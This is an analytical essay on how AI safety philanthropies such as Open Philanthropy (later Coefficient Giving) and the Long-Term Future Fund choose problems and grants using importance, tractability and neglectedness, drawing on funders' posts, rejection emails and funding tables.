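Most of the 2016 post compares AI with other causes, but one passage compares different risks from AI, which is the choice that critics complain about. Karnofsky separated misuse and accidents from risks that come from the widespread use of AI. His main example was automation that increases inequality and leaves many people with worse jobs. Open Philanthropy was "tentatively less likely to focus on this type of risk", for three reasons. He expected it to be "relatively likely to develop gradually, with opportunities to respond as it develops". He also expected the damage to be less extreme, and in particular less likely to amount to a global catastrophe, and he thought the risk "somewhat less neglected". He added that all this could easily change.

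The first reason can affect both importance and neglectedness. If society responds as the harm develops, less harm will occur, which lowers importance. If other people will pay for that response, the problem will become less neglected. A funder can make either adjustment, but should not make both for the same future spending. Gradual harm may also be a reason to fund research early, because a government can make better use of the opportunity to respond if it already knows which responses work.

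The second reason compares how bad the harms could be but leaves out how likely they are. Karnofsky thought a catastrophic accident fairly unlikely, and he gave no probability for serious harm to employment. If that harm were a thousandth as bad as a catastrophe, a hundred times as likely and equally tractable, it would have a tenth of the weight. Questions A and B in the earlier example had the same ratio, and B deserved $9.1 million of the $100 million. A funder who also counts the many future generations that extinction would prevent might judge the harm to jobs to be only a millionth as bad, which would leave almost no money for it. So the passage can justify anything from a modest programme to practically nothing, depending on a value judgement that it doesn't state.

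A threshold for catastrophe can exclude a harm that has a large expected value, because a harm too small to meet the threshold may be almost certain to happen. Karnofsky wrote that his organisation was working in an expected-value framework, and also that it was interested in improbable scenarios with a very high impact. That interest is closer to a preference than to a part of the method, since someone could accept the expected-value framework and still prefer to study likely harms.

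Karnofsky's remaining reason, that automation was "somewhat" less neglected, is weak. If returns to funding are logarithmic, a somewhat less neglected problem should lose only some of its funding. He cited no figure for what others were spending on automation, and he did not claim that research on jobs would be hard.

Whether the harm is gradual also depends on how fast AI improves. Karnofsky warned in the same post that rapid, unexpected progress would make it harder for society to adapt to any of these risks. Ten years later, Coefficient Giving gave short timelines as a reason to hurry. By then it was also inviting proposals on AI-driven job disruption in poorer countries, as part of a $10–30 million call announced in Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026).

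### One year later

Dewey (2017), the programme officer in charge of the AI work, gave an update the following year in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. He still put the chance of transformative AI above 10%, based on conversations with many AI researchers, but he fixed the date at 2036 so that the forecast would not move back each time someone repeated it. He said neglectedness "still looks really high" because few other funders had entered the field despite the growing attention to it. He now thought tractability was towards the top of Open Philanthropy's original range, because researchers had been easier to interest than expected.

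Besides importance, tractability and neglectedness, Dewey mentioned a "major criterion", which was whether the work would be useful if human-level AI arrived within about 20 years. Open Philanthropy increasingly thought it could make the most difference in that case. This is a defensible way to choose research, but it makes the assessment of every project depend partly on the funder's forecast. A question that takes 30 years to answer would fail this criterion, however important it was.

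Dewey's account also includes a reason for neglect that has little to do with beliefs about extinction. Besides technical research, Open Philanthropy wanted research on strategy, meaning how governments and companies should behave as AI advanced. It was "not really sure how to build this field", since no academic discipline already had people with the right mix of skills. Machine learning departments had many people who could work on alignment, so Open Philanthropy gave large grants to senior professors there, while its work on strategy remained scattered and experimental. Nothing in the talk suggests that Dewey thought strategy was less important. If other disputed questions also had no suitable academic discipline, critics may be wrong to attribute their neglect to the donors' priors.

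Dewey's defence of field-building is less convincing. AI researchers disagreed widely about how hard alignment would be, and he reasoned that if the worst outcome was a new field whose problems turned out to be easy, "that seems pretty good". But the money and careers could have gone to something else, and reasoning about the marginal dollar should include that loss.

### Dots for research directions

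Neither man ranked technical research questions by importance, tractability and neglectedness, but some researchers have done so publicly. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) includes a table that gives twelve machine learning problems one to three dots on each criterion. Its four authors worked at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, and an Open Philanthropy fellowship supported Hendrycks. The table was advice to other researchers, however, so it is not evidence of why any funder made a grant.

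In the paper's rubric, a problem gets one dot for importance if progress on it reduces the risk of catastrophes, two if progress directly reduces the risk of potential permanent catastrophes, and three if those permanent catastrophes are more plausible. The scale therefore gives no credit for reducing harm that is common but not catastrophic. The paper leaves out research on fairness, privacy, ethics and policy to limit its scope, though its authors strongly supported that research. The omission is reasonable in a technical paper, but it means the table is not evidence that fairness research would score badly.

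The rubric for neglectedness is the most objective of the three. One dot means the problem is among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences, and three dots mean few papers on it appear there consistently. Anyone could check this by counting papers, but the four authors reported no counts and didn't explain how they agreed on the marks. The rubric also covers only machine learning conferences, so it misses unpublished work inside companies and research in other disciplines.

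In 2022 Hendrycks co-wrote a longer list for the Effective Altruism Forum, *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, from the perspective of preventing human extinction or a similar disaster. The post says that many academic readers of the earlier paper would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. This gives limited support to the charge of false neutrality. Those readers saw the scores without the full argument behind them, but the rubric they saw did mention permanent catastrophes.

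The 2022 post is more open about its reasons. It briefly explains every mark, so a researcher who thinks a mark is unfair can see which claims to dispute. It also lists criticisms that other people have made of each research area. Transparency, which is research into how AI models work internally, gets three dots for importance but only one each for neglectedness and tractability. The stated reasons are that the area already has plenty of funding and a large community, and that its researchers have missed goals they set themselves. The post does not add up the dots, but doing so puts transparency joint last of the twelve areas.

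Some of the explanations are weaker. Using machine learning to defend against cyberattacks gets three dots for neglectedness because security researchers don't have enough computing power, but a lack of computing power isn't evidence that few people work on it. Cooperative AI, which aims to get AI systems to cooperate with one another and with people, gets three dots because it has few researchers. A commenter pointed out that Google Scholar had indexed nearly 10,000 papers in 2020 alone on multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several AI systems learn together. The area is crowded if those papers count as cooperative AI research, and leaving them out would need an explanation.

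Some marks also changed between the two lists. Defending models against deliberate attempts to fool them and using AI to clarify human values each rose from two dots to three for importance. Anomaly detection, which means spotting unusual inputs or behaviour, fell from three dots to two for tractability. The post has no explanation for these changes. One dot is a large change on a three-dot scale, and overlapping groups of authors made these changes within about a year. Hendrycks and his colleagues had called the 2021 table a rough sketch, and the changes suggest that this description was accurate.

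### The case for more money

The broad case for AI safety has also changed since 2016. 80,000 Hours has replaced its 2022 profile of existential risk from AI with *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* (Fenwick and Qureshi, 2025), first published in July 2025. Zershaaneh Qureshi explained that the old article made a mostly theoretical case, while the new one uses recent empirical evidence. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* rates the problem "highest priority" but calls the empirical support "far from definitive". Both judgments can hold in an expected-value framework, but the rating then depends heavily on the stakes, and a critic who doubts the stakes will not find the new experiments very persuasive.

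In October 2025, just before it adopted its current name, Coefficient Giving appealed to other donors in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*. The article's main claim is that Coefficient Giving can typically offer them opportunities "2-5x as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding". It gives four reasons: Good Ventures declines some outstanding opportunities, policy groups need a variety of donors to be credible, new donors might correct Coefficient Giving's blind spots, and the whole field is underfunded. The article does not calculate how these reasons produce a factor of two to five.

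Such a factor might arise because many grantees want only a minority of their money to come from Good Ventures, so a dollar from someone else can allow them to accept another dollar from it. Suppose a dollar does one unit of good in Good Ventures' marginal grant and r units at the grantee. The outside dollar then does r units, and the extra dollar from Good Ventures adds r − 1, because it would have done one unit elsewhere. The total gain is 2r − 1, which is two if r is 1.5 and five if r is 3. If r is 1, the extra dollar adds nothing. Coefficient Giving may have something quite different in mind, but a short calculation like this would have let readers judge the claim.

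A factor of two to five is only 0.6 to 1.4 points on the 80,000 Hours scale, a gap that would make two problems hard to rank. Grants within one field are easier to compare than whole problems, so the claim could still be right. But it is part of a pitch to donors who can give at least $250,000 a year, which is probably a reason for them to discount it a little.

The claim counts against the idea that the criteria explain what Good Ventures funds, because a donor who followed them exactly would not pass up something twice as good as its marginal grant. The need for varied donors partly explains the discrepancy. A conservative policy group may lose influence if its money comes from the wrong donor, in which case a dollar from Good Ventures achieves less there. But Coefficient Giving also says that Good Ventures simply chooses not to pursue some outstanding opportunities. Those refusals can't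 be due to low importance, tractability or neglectedness, at least as Coefficient Giving scores them.

Coefficient Giving thought it "very likely" that there were high-impact gaps for other philanthropists to fill. It also acknowledged that it had been slow to act on its belief that progress in AI was making technical safety research more productive, and that it was still catching up. So for a time its spending did not reflect its own view of tractability. Critics can fairly cite this as evidence that a question may go unfunded even when it scores well on importance, tractability and neglectedness.

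To show that AI safety was neglected, Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropists spent about 20 times as much on climate change in 2023 ($9–15 billion) as on AI safety in 2024, which implies roughly $450–750 million for AI safety. The comparison is less subjective than most of the case because it rests on spending figures. But it leaves out corporate and government spending, and it shows that AI safety is *under*funded only to someone who already thinks AI is at least roughly as great a risk as climate change.

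### A billion dollars in 2026

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. The head of this grantmaking wrote that many experts now expected transformative AI sooner, and that she did too, because of rapid progress, the spread of coding agents, AI companies' revenue and her own daily use of AI. She was uncertain about these projections but thought most of the work was worth doing even if transformative AI took longer to arrive.

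This growth should lower the field's score for neglectedness. If other donors gave the same as in 2024, Coefficient Giving's increase would bring philanthropic spending to two to three times its earlier level. This estimate is rough, partly because some of the new commitments cover several years. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar would do only a third to a half as much good as before, unless a rise in importance or tractability made up the difference. Coefficient Giving has given reasons to think both rose, including shorter timelines, better research tools and a larger supply of qualified researchers. It has not said by how much, and it still describes its aim as progress on "the most important and neglected problems".

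Money may no longer be the scarce resource in AI safety. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to deploy tens of billions of dollars over the next several years, but that there are too few advisers to find good uses for it. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind*, which introduces a call for people to start new AI safety organisations, identifies talent as the bottleneck. A question can then have ample funding available and still have nobody working on it, so counting dollars would not show that it is neglected.

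*Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a forum post about the same shortage, attributes most of the gaps to a lack of promising applications. Perhaps most of the activities that would improve the outcome of transformative AI have no significant project, and for most of these, funders never receive a good proposal. A lack of good proposals could therefore be a third reason a question goes unstudied, besides a low score and a donor's bias. This is plausible for a topic like AI policy in a country with few specialists.

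For questions outside the donors' main concern, though, the number of applications is poor evidence of researchers' interest. Coefficient Giving states in its *Frequently Asked Questions* about Project Tailwind that it automatically filters out any submission not directly related to catastrophic risks from AI. It is entitled to limit a call to one subject, and it announced the limit. But someone who wants to study discrimination by AI systems has little reason to apply, so the absence of such a proposal doesn't show whether anyone wanted to write one.

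Project Tailwind's advertising also makes the gaps sound more neglected than they are. Its front page, Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, describes "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". The list of suggested projects, Coefficient Giving's *Build something important*, is more careful, and states that a project's inclusion does not mean nobody is working on the problem. Every idea on the list has the backing of a grantmaker who has looked into the problem and would like to pay someone to solve it. The list openly relies on somebody's judgement, so it is hard to call it false neutrality.

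### Hedged, but hard to check

These documents contain less false neutrality than critics suggest, if the term means passing off a judgement as a measurement. The table sorts the documents' main inputs by their basis and by how the writers presented them.

| Source | Input | What it rests on | How the writers presented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Chance of transformative AI within 20 years | Judgement, with some inputs unpublished | Highly debatable |
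| Karnofsky | Few organisations work on AI risk | Survey of the field, without a spending total | Fairly strong, with room for doubt |
| Karnofsky | Lower rank for jobs and inequality | Judgement | Tentative |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Neglectedness of technical problems | Rubric that others could check, without counts | Rough sketch |
| Coefficient Giving | Climate philanthropy about 20 times larger | Spending figures | Estimate |
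| Coefficient Giving | Opportunities 2–5 times as cost-effective | No published calculation | Belief |
| Coefficient Giving | Shorter timelines | Judgement | Personal and uncertain |

Only the climate comparison comes close to a measurement, and the writers hedged nearly everything else. Karnofsky in particular anticipated most of the possible criticisms of his sources and social circle. Much of what he wrote indicates that the choice of AI safety did not come from a neutral formula.

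Karnofsky's admission that his estimate is debatable does not show critics which assumption matters most, or how far it would have to change to alter the ranking. The unpublished inputs, confidential conversations and unexplained factor of two to five leave critics with the same problem. This weakens the funders' best defence, which is that the framework breaks a belief into parts that an opponent can dispute.

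The published reasoning has also become less detailed as the sums have grown. In 2016, when Open Philanthropy was mainly committing staff time, Karnofsky addressed each criterion in turn and gave a probability. The 2026 announcement of more than $1 billion mentions importance and neglectedness without estimating either. Coefficient Giving may well have better estimates internally, but critics cannot dispute estimates that are not published. They can still dispute the passage on jobs, where Karnofsky gave three separate reasons, each of which could turn out to be false.

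## How individual grants are decided

The reasons funders publish mostly concern whole problems. They decide mostly in private whether a particular applicant gets money. Outsiders know about these decisions from applicants who published their correspondence and grantmakers who wrote about their jobs. Such accounts can show what procedures a funder follows and what reasons it gives, but not how common either is, because the people who write them usually have a complaint to make or a vacancy to fill. The reason a funder gives may also differ from the one that decided the grant.

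Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes how a grant is typically decided. An investigator finds a person or group that might be worth funding and writes a short note for senior staff. If they are interested, the investigator spends one to three months learning more, which takes about 20 hours of the potential grantee's time, and then makes a longer written case to managers and leaders, who discuss it and decide. A partner such as the Good Ventures Foundation must then approve the payment, but over 99.5% of the grants that reach that point have gone through. Some senior staff can also recommend grants from a small pool without the standard approval.

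The investigator asks why the work would have an impact, what might go wrong, and how the grantee would use larger or smaller sums. The last question is about the marginal dollar, as the framework recommends. But no step requires a score for importance, tractability or neglectedness, so these criteria affect the decision only to the extent that the investigator and the approvers consider them.

### A rejected applicant's evidence

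The most detailed outside account comes from Jason Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a group that lobbied the US Congress for laws against catastrophic AI risk. In 2025, after CAIP had run out of money, he published several of the funders' rejection emails. He thinks advocacy deserves money that now goes to research, since by his count the field has three researchers for every advocate. That view and his experience as a rejected applicant are reasons to treat his conclusions with some caution, but the emails are still useful evidence.

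Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) wrote in an email that it admired CAIP's policy ideas but that CAIP's "counterfactual impact does not clear our especially high bar" for lobbying groups. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with a grant and what would have happened without it. The bar was high because donations for lobbying get less favourable tax treatment, which makes them scarce. Open Philanthropy added that several other organisations were now doing great work in the same field, and that its staff had doubts about CAIP's political skills, though CAIP's lobbying record was better than they had first thought. The email contained no scores and did not explain where the bar was.

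These reasons concern what an additional grant to CAIP would achieve. The presence of other good organisations bears on neglectedness, and doubts about CAIP's skills bear on how much its money would achieve. Importance does not come up, presumably because both sides agreed on it. If the email is accurate, CAIP missed out because of what the staff thought of its abilities, and the donors' beliefs about AI had little to do with it. This fits the critics' complaint badly. It doesn't fit the funders' defence very well either, because the framework ranks problems and gives the same score to different teams working on the same problem.

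Open Philanthropy published criteria for its AI governance grants. Green-Lowe lists six: theory of change (how the work is supposed to achieve its goal), track record, strategic judgment, awareness of risks, cost-effectiveness and budget size. Staff weighed them "holistically", and he could match only about half of them to the email. *Our grantmaking process*, from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, also begins its list with theory of change and track record. Neither importance nor neglectedness is a separate criterion on Green-Lowe's list, though a grantmaker could consider both under cost-effectiveness.

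The other funders explained less. Longview wrote that it knew of more promising opportunities in AI policy than its donors could fund. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a form letter. An evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". Green-Lowe cites two other applicants, the research group Apart Research and a senior director at the Brookings Institution, who had similar experiences with Open Philanthropy. Three complaints show that Open Philanthropy, which has made hundreds of AI grants, sometimes gives thin explanations, but they don't show how often.

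A commenter on CAIP's appeal for donations named eight organisations and individuals who had declined to fund it, and thought outsiders should take the refusals seriously. The refusals would be strong evidence if all eight had judged CAIP independently, but little stronger than a single refusal if they relied on the same few opinions. The SFF evaluator did rely on other people's opinions, and CAIP quoted a funder who had heard from third parties that CAIP was not a valuable opportunity. CAIP also blamed its closure partly on its own mistakes, including some in hiring.

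### Who does the judging

Green-Lowe looked up the staff of five funders (Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF) on LinkedIn and in their official biographies. He found nobody working on AI safety grants who had made grants for a foundation outside effective altruism. One person had spent ten years as a chief development officer, a job that mostly involves raising money. Three had a few years' experience at ordinary non-profits, and two had worked briefly at one. Longview employed someone who had run nuclear security grants at the Carnegie Corporation for a decade, but that person was not on its AI team.

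Anyone can repeat this census, though online profiles are incomplete and Green-Lowe asked readers for corrections. Its implications are less clear, because experience at a large foundation might not help anyone judge alignment research. The census is better evidence for the narrower claim that AI safety grantmakers mostly learned the job from one another. Karnofsky worried in 2016 that his staff were in an echo chamber, and nine years of hiring do not seem to have done much to fix that.

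In the comments, the manager of another non-profit defended Open Philanthropy, writing that its relevant teams had about ten people in total and already talked to a great many people with policy experience, including staff at the think tank RAND and at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy had helped to found. Green-Lowe replied that most people at both organizations are researchers, who know what a good law would contain but have never had to get one passed. He wanted funders to hire people who had worked on campaigns or in government.

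### The argument over rubrics

Green-Lowe's other remedy is a written rubric that lists the funder's criteria, the points attached to each, and what an applicant must do to earn them. He had spent five years helping some 30 counties in the western United States divide up money for homelessness services. There, a rehousing programme could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to 3 for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored the criteria that couldn't be counted, and everyone could see the results. He would let a funder override the total score if someone wrote down why.

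Green-Lowe's best argument for rubrics is that people can criticise them. Ability Central, a foundation that funds disability work, has a rubric that gives five times as many points for having people with disabilities in leadership as for showing that the project is needed. Green-Lowe thinks this is the wrong balance, and he can argue about it because the foundation wrote it down. Nobody outside Open Philanthropy could find a similar mistake in how it chooses grants. Funders say that using importance, tractability and neglectedness opens their choice of causes to this kind of criticism, so it is awkward that they don't open their choice of grants to it too. Expense is a poor excuse, since Green-Lowe estimates that half a percent of Open Philanthropy's AI governance budget would pay for a couple of full-time staff to write rubrics.

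The comparison with homelessness also shows where his proposal is weak. A county can count how many people now have housing, but Green-Lowe himself argues that nobody can tell which AI governance grants have worked, because a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, and by then it is too late to change the grants. Points for meetings with congressional staff would therefore measure something that may have little to do with the risk. The scoring would be more consistent and easier to dispute, but not necessarily more accurate.

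One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that advocacy groups would game such targets, for instance by arranging hundreds of meetings with unimportant staffers. Green-Lowe would add points for the quality of the meetings, and he observes that restaurants keep their kitchens cleaner because they know what health inspectors look for. Gaming is a reasonable worry for targets that applicants can inflate. It is a much less convincing reason for a funder to withhold its own priorities, such as how much weight it gives to extinction compared with lesser harms, although applicants who knew those priorities might learn to describe every project in terms of extinction.

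A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund answered more bluntly that he doubted any functional fund in the world had formal criteria, though Green-Lowe links to several that seem to. His better point was that the fund deliberately employs people with different principles, so it has no single set of criteria to publish. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund also presents its grantmakers' range of views as something to embrace. Green-Lowe replies that each grantmaker could publish their own criteria. This seems right, because an applicant who doesn't know which reviewer will read the proposal gains little from the reviewers' diversity.

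Another fund manager in effective altruism wrote that he would not use a rubric, because venture capitalists don't pick start-ups that way. He planned to recommend grants according to his own models of what is globally important, and he expected to turn down competent people working on problems he did not think mattered. He considered neglectedness, but his own view of the world came first. This is almost exactly what critics accuse funders of doing, but he regarded it as a strength because backing his own predictions would show him which of them were wrong. He may well learn from this over the years, but that does not help an applicant whose question he has misjudged.

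One commenter criticized Open Philanthropy's political judgement even more harshly than Green-Lowe did, but didn't want rubrics. The commenter thought people short of time could make rough bets, as long as they were good at it.

### Scores without criteria

At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager, called the principal investigator, rates each application from −5 to +5, and other managers may add their own ratings. The fund makes the grant if the average rating passes a threshold. That threshold was 2.9 when the fund described the system, up from a historical range of 2.0 to 2.5.

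The threshold corresponds to λ, the cut-off in the budget rule, so raising it when money is short is sound marginal reasoning. An application that averaged 2.6 would have passed under the old threshold and failed under the new one, even if reviewers thought just as highly of it.

Averaging scores conflicts with the argument for diverse reviewers. Suppose three managers give a project 5, 2 and 1. The average is 2.7, and the project fails. If all three had given it a lukewarm 3, it would have passed. A fund that averages the scores of people with different principles will tend to support projects that none of them minds over projects on unusual questions that only one of them is enthusiastic about.

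A single score also hides the manager's reasons. Neither an applicant who gets a 2 nor a critic can tell whether the manager thought the problem unimportant, the plan hopeless or the field crowded. Three separate scores would show this and take the manager only a little longer. The fund has been open in other ways. *The grant decision boundary* lists fictionalised versions of grants that the fund only just accepted or rejected, so donors can see roughly what more money would pay for. One effective altruist grantmaker said he would like to give applicants more feedback if his fund had about three times as many grantmakers, but that faster decisions and more reviewers for each grant came first.

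A Long-Term Future Fund manager once suggested to Green-Lowe that funders might apply the framework's arithmetic to individual grants by counting the "micro-dooms" each dollar averts. A micro-doom is a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, so a project that cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points would avert 100 of them. Funders could then compare lobbying with technical research in the same unit. No funder mentioned such an estimate to CAIP, and when Green-Lowe asked again in 2025, the manager had lost faith in the idea. He now thought that correct estimates of cost-effectiveness were very difficult, so "we mostly just have to make best guess qualitative judgements". He believed most grantmakers felt the same.

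This is one man's impression of his colleagues, but he was well placed to form it, and nothing in the funders' emails contradicts it. AI safety grantmakers seem to think in terms of the three criteria without calculating anything. Green-Lowe goes further, arguing that if funders cannot compare grants even to the nearest power of ten, they should support every plausible project in the most effective category, which he takes to be advocacy. But funders would need the same kind of estimate to identify the most effective category.

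### Finding the applicants

Coefficient Giving's staff identify most of their grantees themselves and only occasionally hold open calls, whereas people arguing about rubrics assume that funders choose among applicants. Jake Mendel, a grantmaker on its technical AI safety team, writes in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025) that "grantmakers don't just evaluate proposals; we elicit them." He spends most of his time describing projects he would like to fund, pitching them to researchers and steering applicants towards more ambitious plans.

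In Mendel's example, a researcher called Jason Gross asked for $10,000 of computing power for an experiment. The funder initiated an increase, and after several conversations Mendel gave Gross and a colleague $1 million to start a much larger project in formal software verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a program does what it should. They founded a company, and Mendel says they would have been very unlikely to attempt something so ambitious without the grant.

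In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026), Luke Muehlhauser describes how his colleagues at Coefficient Giving identify a critical gap, recruit a founder and help set up an organisation to fill it. As they came to expect transformative AI sooner, they put more effort into this and closed an open call for proposals to free up staff, though he would rather have kept the call open too.

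Recruiting founders gives a funder's beliefs more influence than choosing among applications does. Suppose a hundred people answer an open call, and 20 of them want to study a question that the funder considers minor. The funder accepts half of the other 80 applications and a tenth of these 20. The minor question still gets 2 of the 42 grants, and a critic can point to 18 rejections. Now suppose the funder instead lists the gaps it sees and recruits people to fill them. The minor question isn't on the list, so it gets no grants, and there are no rejections for a critic to point to. Applicants to an open call decide what the funder has to consider, but a funder who recruits decides what is missing, who should supply it and how large it should be, and then also judges the plan.

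An open call isn't neutral, since applicants try to guess what the funder wants. A funder who takes neglectedness seriously also has good reason to look for valuable work that nobody has proposed. Recruiting founders to do that work may be the closest any grantmaker comes to acting on the three criteria. But a funder's mistaken prior also does the most damage there, because people with different priors don't get to suggest projects.

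Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, suggests separating ideas from the people who carry them out. Her example is the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which invites proposals for preparing the world for advanced AI. It pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes and helps find funding and a leader for the project. Someone with a good idea can therefore get it considered without having to run an organisation. This lets more people suggest ideas, but the institute still chooses which ones to publish.

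### What decides which gaps get noticed

A carefully argued list of gaps would answer some of these worries. Kim gathered from conversations with grantmakers that major funders had no explicit written strategy to judge proposals against. Her evidence is second-hand, but Mendel called his own team's strategy "underdeveloped". He told readers that if the team wasn't funding something they wanted it to fund, it probably lacked the time to think about it or the expertise to recognise a good proposal.

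One of his colleagues made the same point from experience, commenting below the post that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and worse grants in theory and in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models), because nobody else knew those fields as well. The colleague suspected that the team was neglecting other areas of similar size, which it could fund once someone arrived to lead them. A more critical commenter in the same thread thought that most of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers lacked a good technical understanding of the hard parts of alignment, and that hiring one person who had it might double the amount of really well-directed money.

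A question can go unfunded because no one on the staff understands it, even if the funder would consider it important. The team had only three grant investigators in November 2025, few enough that one person's background can determine whether the funder considers a whole research area. A lack of expertise may also have delayed grants for advocacy. An Open Philanthropy employee wrote in a forum discussion that the organisation was keen on advocacy but had taken a while to find staff who knew the field well enough to start making grants.

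Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work. At Coefficient Giving, which he had just left, he regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them properly. He thinks even a week spent looking into an unexamined area could turn up exciting opportunities. He also says donors sometimes firmly oppose work that a grantmaker would like to support. This had not troubled him much, but it had been a far bigger problem for some people he knew. Critics who blame donors' opinions can therefore cite an insider, though he considered the staff shortage the more serious obstacle.

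Who joins that staff therefore matters a great deal, and the three criteria do appear by name in hiring. One of more than 1,500 applicants posted Coefficient Giving's rejection email below Muehlhauser's article. The email said that the strongest candidates suggested projects that were "plausibly important, neglected, and tractable", and that they tended to have prior exposure to AI safety, biosecurity or a related field and a specific account of why the work matters. The framework therefore influences grants through the selection of staff. The people hired have also mostly shown that they share their employer's view of what is important, which is sensible recruitment for an organisation with a mission but makes it less likely that anyone inside will question the ranking.

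### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's way

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes evaluated grants for SFF, was puzzled by Muehlhauser's claim that money would go unspent for lack of grantmakers. He named five organisations that he thought could use another $10 million well. He wrote that SFF takes on people from the community for a month or two, and that they direct millions of dollars to groups that seem good and underfunded. He argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this works, and that SFF should stop if it doesn't.

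Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a group that Coefficient Giving likes might still lack money. The group might want money from other donors, which is scarcer. It might have a use for money that would do some good, but less than Coefficient Giving requires. It might have found new uses for money since its last grant, or still be waiting in the queue, and staff haven't had time to look. Only the second reason comes from comparing grants by how much good they do, and the last two come from a shortage of staff time.

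Outsiders cannot tell whether an unfunded group fell below the required return or is still in the queue. A critic therefore cannot infer a low score from a lack of funding, and a funder cannot call the neglect justified without disclosing which reason applies. Another commenter suggested that Coefficient Giving should at least tell SFF the reason. That would take little effort and would stop SFF's evaluators from confusing a delay with a rejection.

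As far as Muehlhauser knew, almost all of SFF's grants go to people who apply. Its evaluators are temporary, so no permanent staff member can exclude the same question year after year. Applicants get anonymous comments from the evaluators and can ask one round of follow-up questions, which is more than CAIP got from most of its other funders. Jaan Tallinn's priorities still influence the decisions, but applicants know them in advance.

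The drawback is shallower investigation. Muehlhauser knew of private information that made him doubt some of SFF's grantees, and he wondered whether evaluators with more time would have chosen them. The evaluator who deferred to "DC people" may be another example, since deferring is the obvious choice for someone with a month or two to assess an unfamiliar field. An open process allows more questions to be considered, but hurried evaluators may answer them by repeating what well-connected people already think.

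### A community that trains its own judges

Academic researchers have tried to explain how those shared opinions form. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines how the AI safety community develops and sustains itself in four places: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. The paper concludes that several overlapping groups, drawn together by effective altruism and concern about existential risk, have become a single "epistemic community", meaning one with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. It also finds that the community's recruitment and research reinforce each other.

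Ahmed and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers posted on the same forums. The example could easily be extended so that she becomes a grantmaker and funds the next student group. Ahmed and colleagues do cite money as one cause of the community's growth, particularly the grants made in 2022 by the Future Fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire, before his exchange went bankrupt.

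The study makes it more plausible that funders' priors are self-perpetuating. It isn't direct evidence about grants, because grantmaking is not one of the four places it examines. It also doesn't cover parallel groups such as AI ethics researchers, so it can't show that AI safety is any more closed than they are. Most academic fields train their own referees and share assumptions that outsiders find odd. The paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. According to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the editors make a related charge against the technology industry in their introduction, arguing that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what mainstream computer scientists can publish. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, also announced early results from a second project by Ahmed and her colleagues,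 on how alignment researchers work.

Interviews with people in the field suggest a less uniform community. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 for their own views on what might go wrong, what research would reduce existential risk the most, and what mistakes the field had made. Many thought the main threat was a takeover by misaligned AI, but he met more opposition to the standard views than he had expected and found the field split on many important questions. The sample was small and possibly skewed, and some key organisations were missing from it.

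The two studies are compatible if AI safety researchers broadly agree that AI could be catastrophic but disagree about what to do. In that case, a funder that takes advice only from these researchers will get similar answers about importance from all of them, but the answers about tractability will depend on whom it asks.

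## What grant and publication records show

Grant databases and conference proceedings cover years of work by thousands of people, far more than the handful of cases covered by rejection emails and grantmakers' recollections. They therefore give a better picture of how much money there is, how much of it comes from one source and which topics attract research. They are worse evidence of motives, because a database doesn't record why a topic has no grants.

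### From $9 million to almost $2 billion a year

80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* reports that donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017. It puts all philanthropic funding for the field up to mid-2026 at under $5 billion, which is a best guess. By then Coefficient Giving, by far the largest AI safety funder, had given over $6 billion to all causes, more than half of it outside AI safety. The author used to work for Coefficient Giving, which is also 80,000 Hours' main funder. These ties gave the author access to an unpublished figure, but they are also a reason to want a second count.

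The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of eleven funders for grant seekers, provides a table with rounded figures and the smallest funders combined.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1,000m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m |
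| Six smaller funders | about $25m | about $60m |
| Total | about $550m | about $1,790m |

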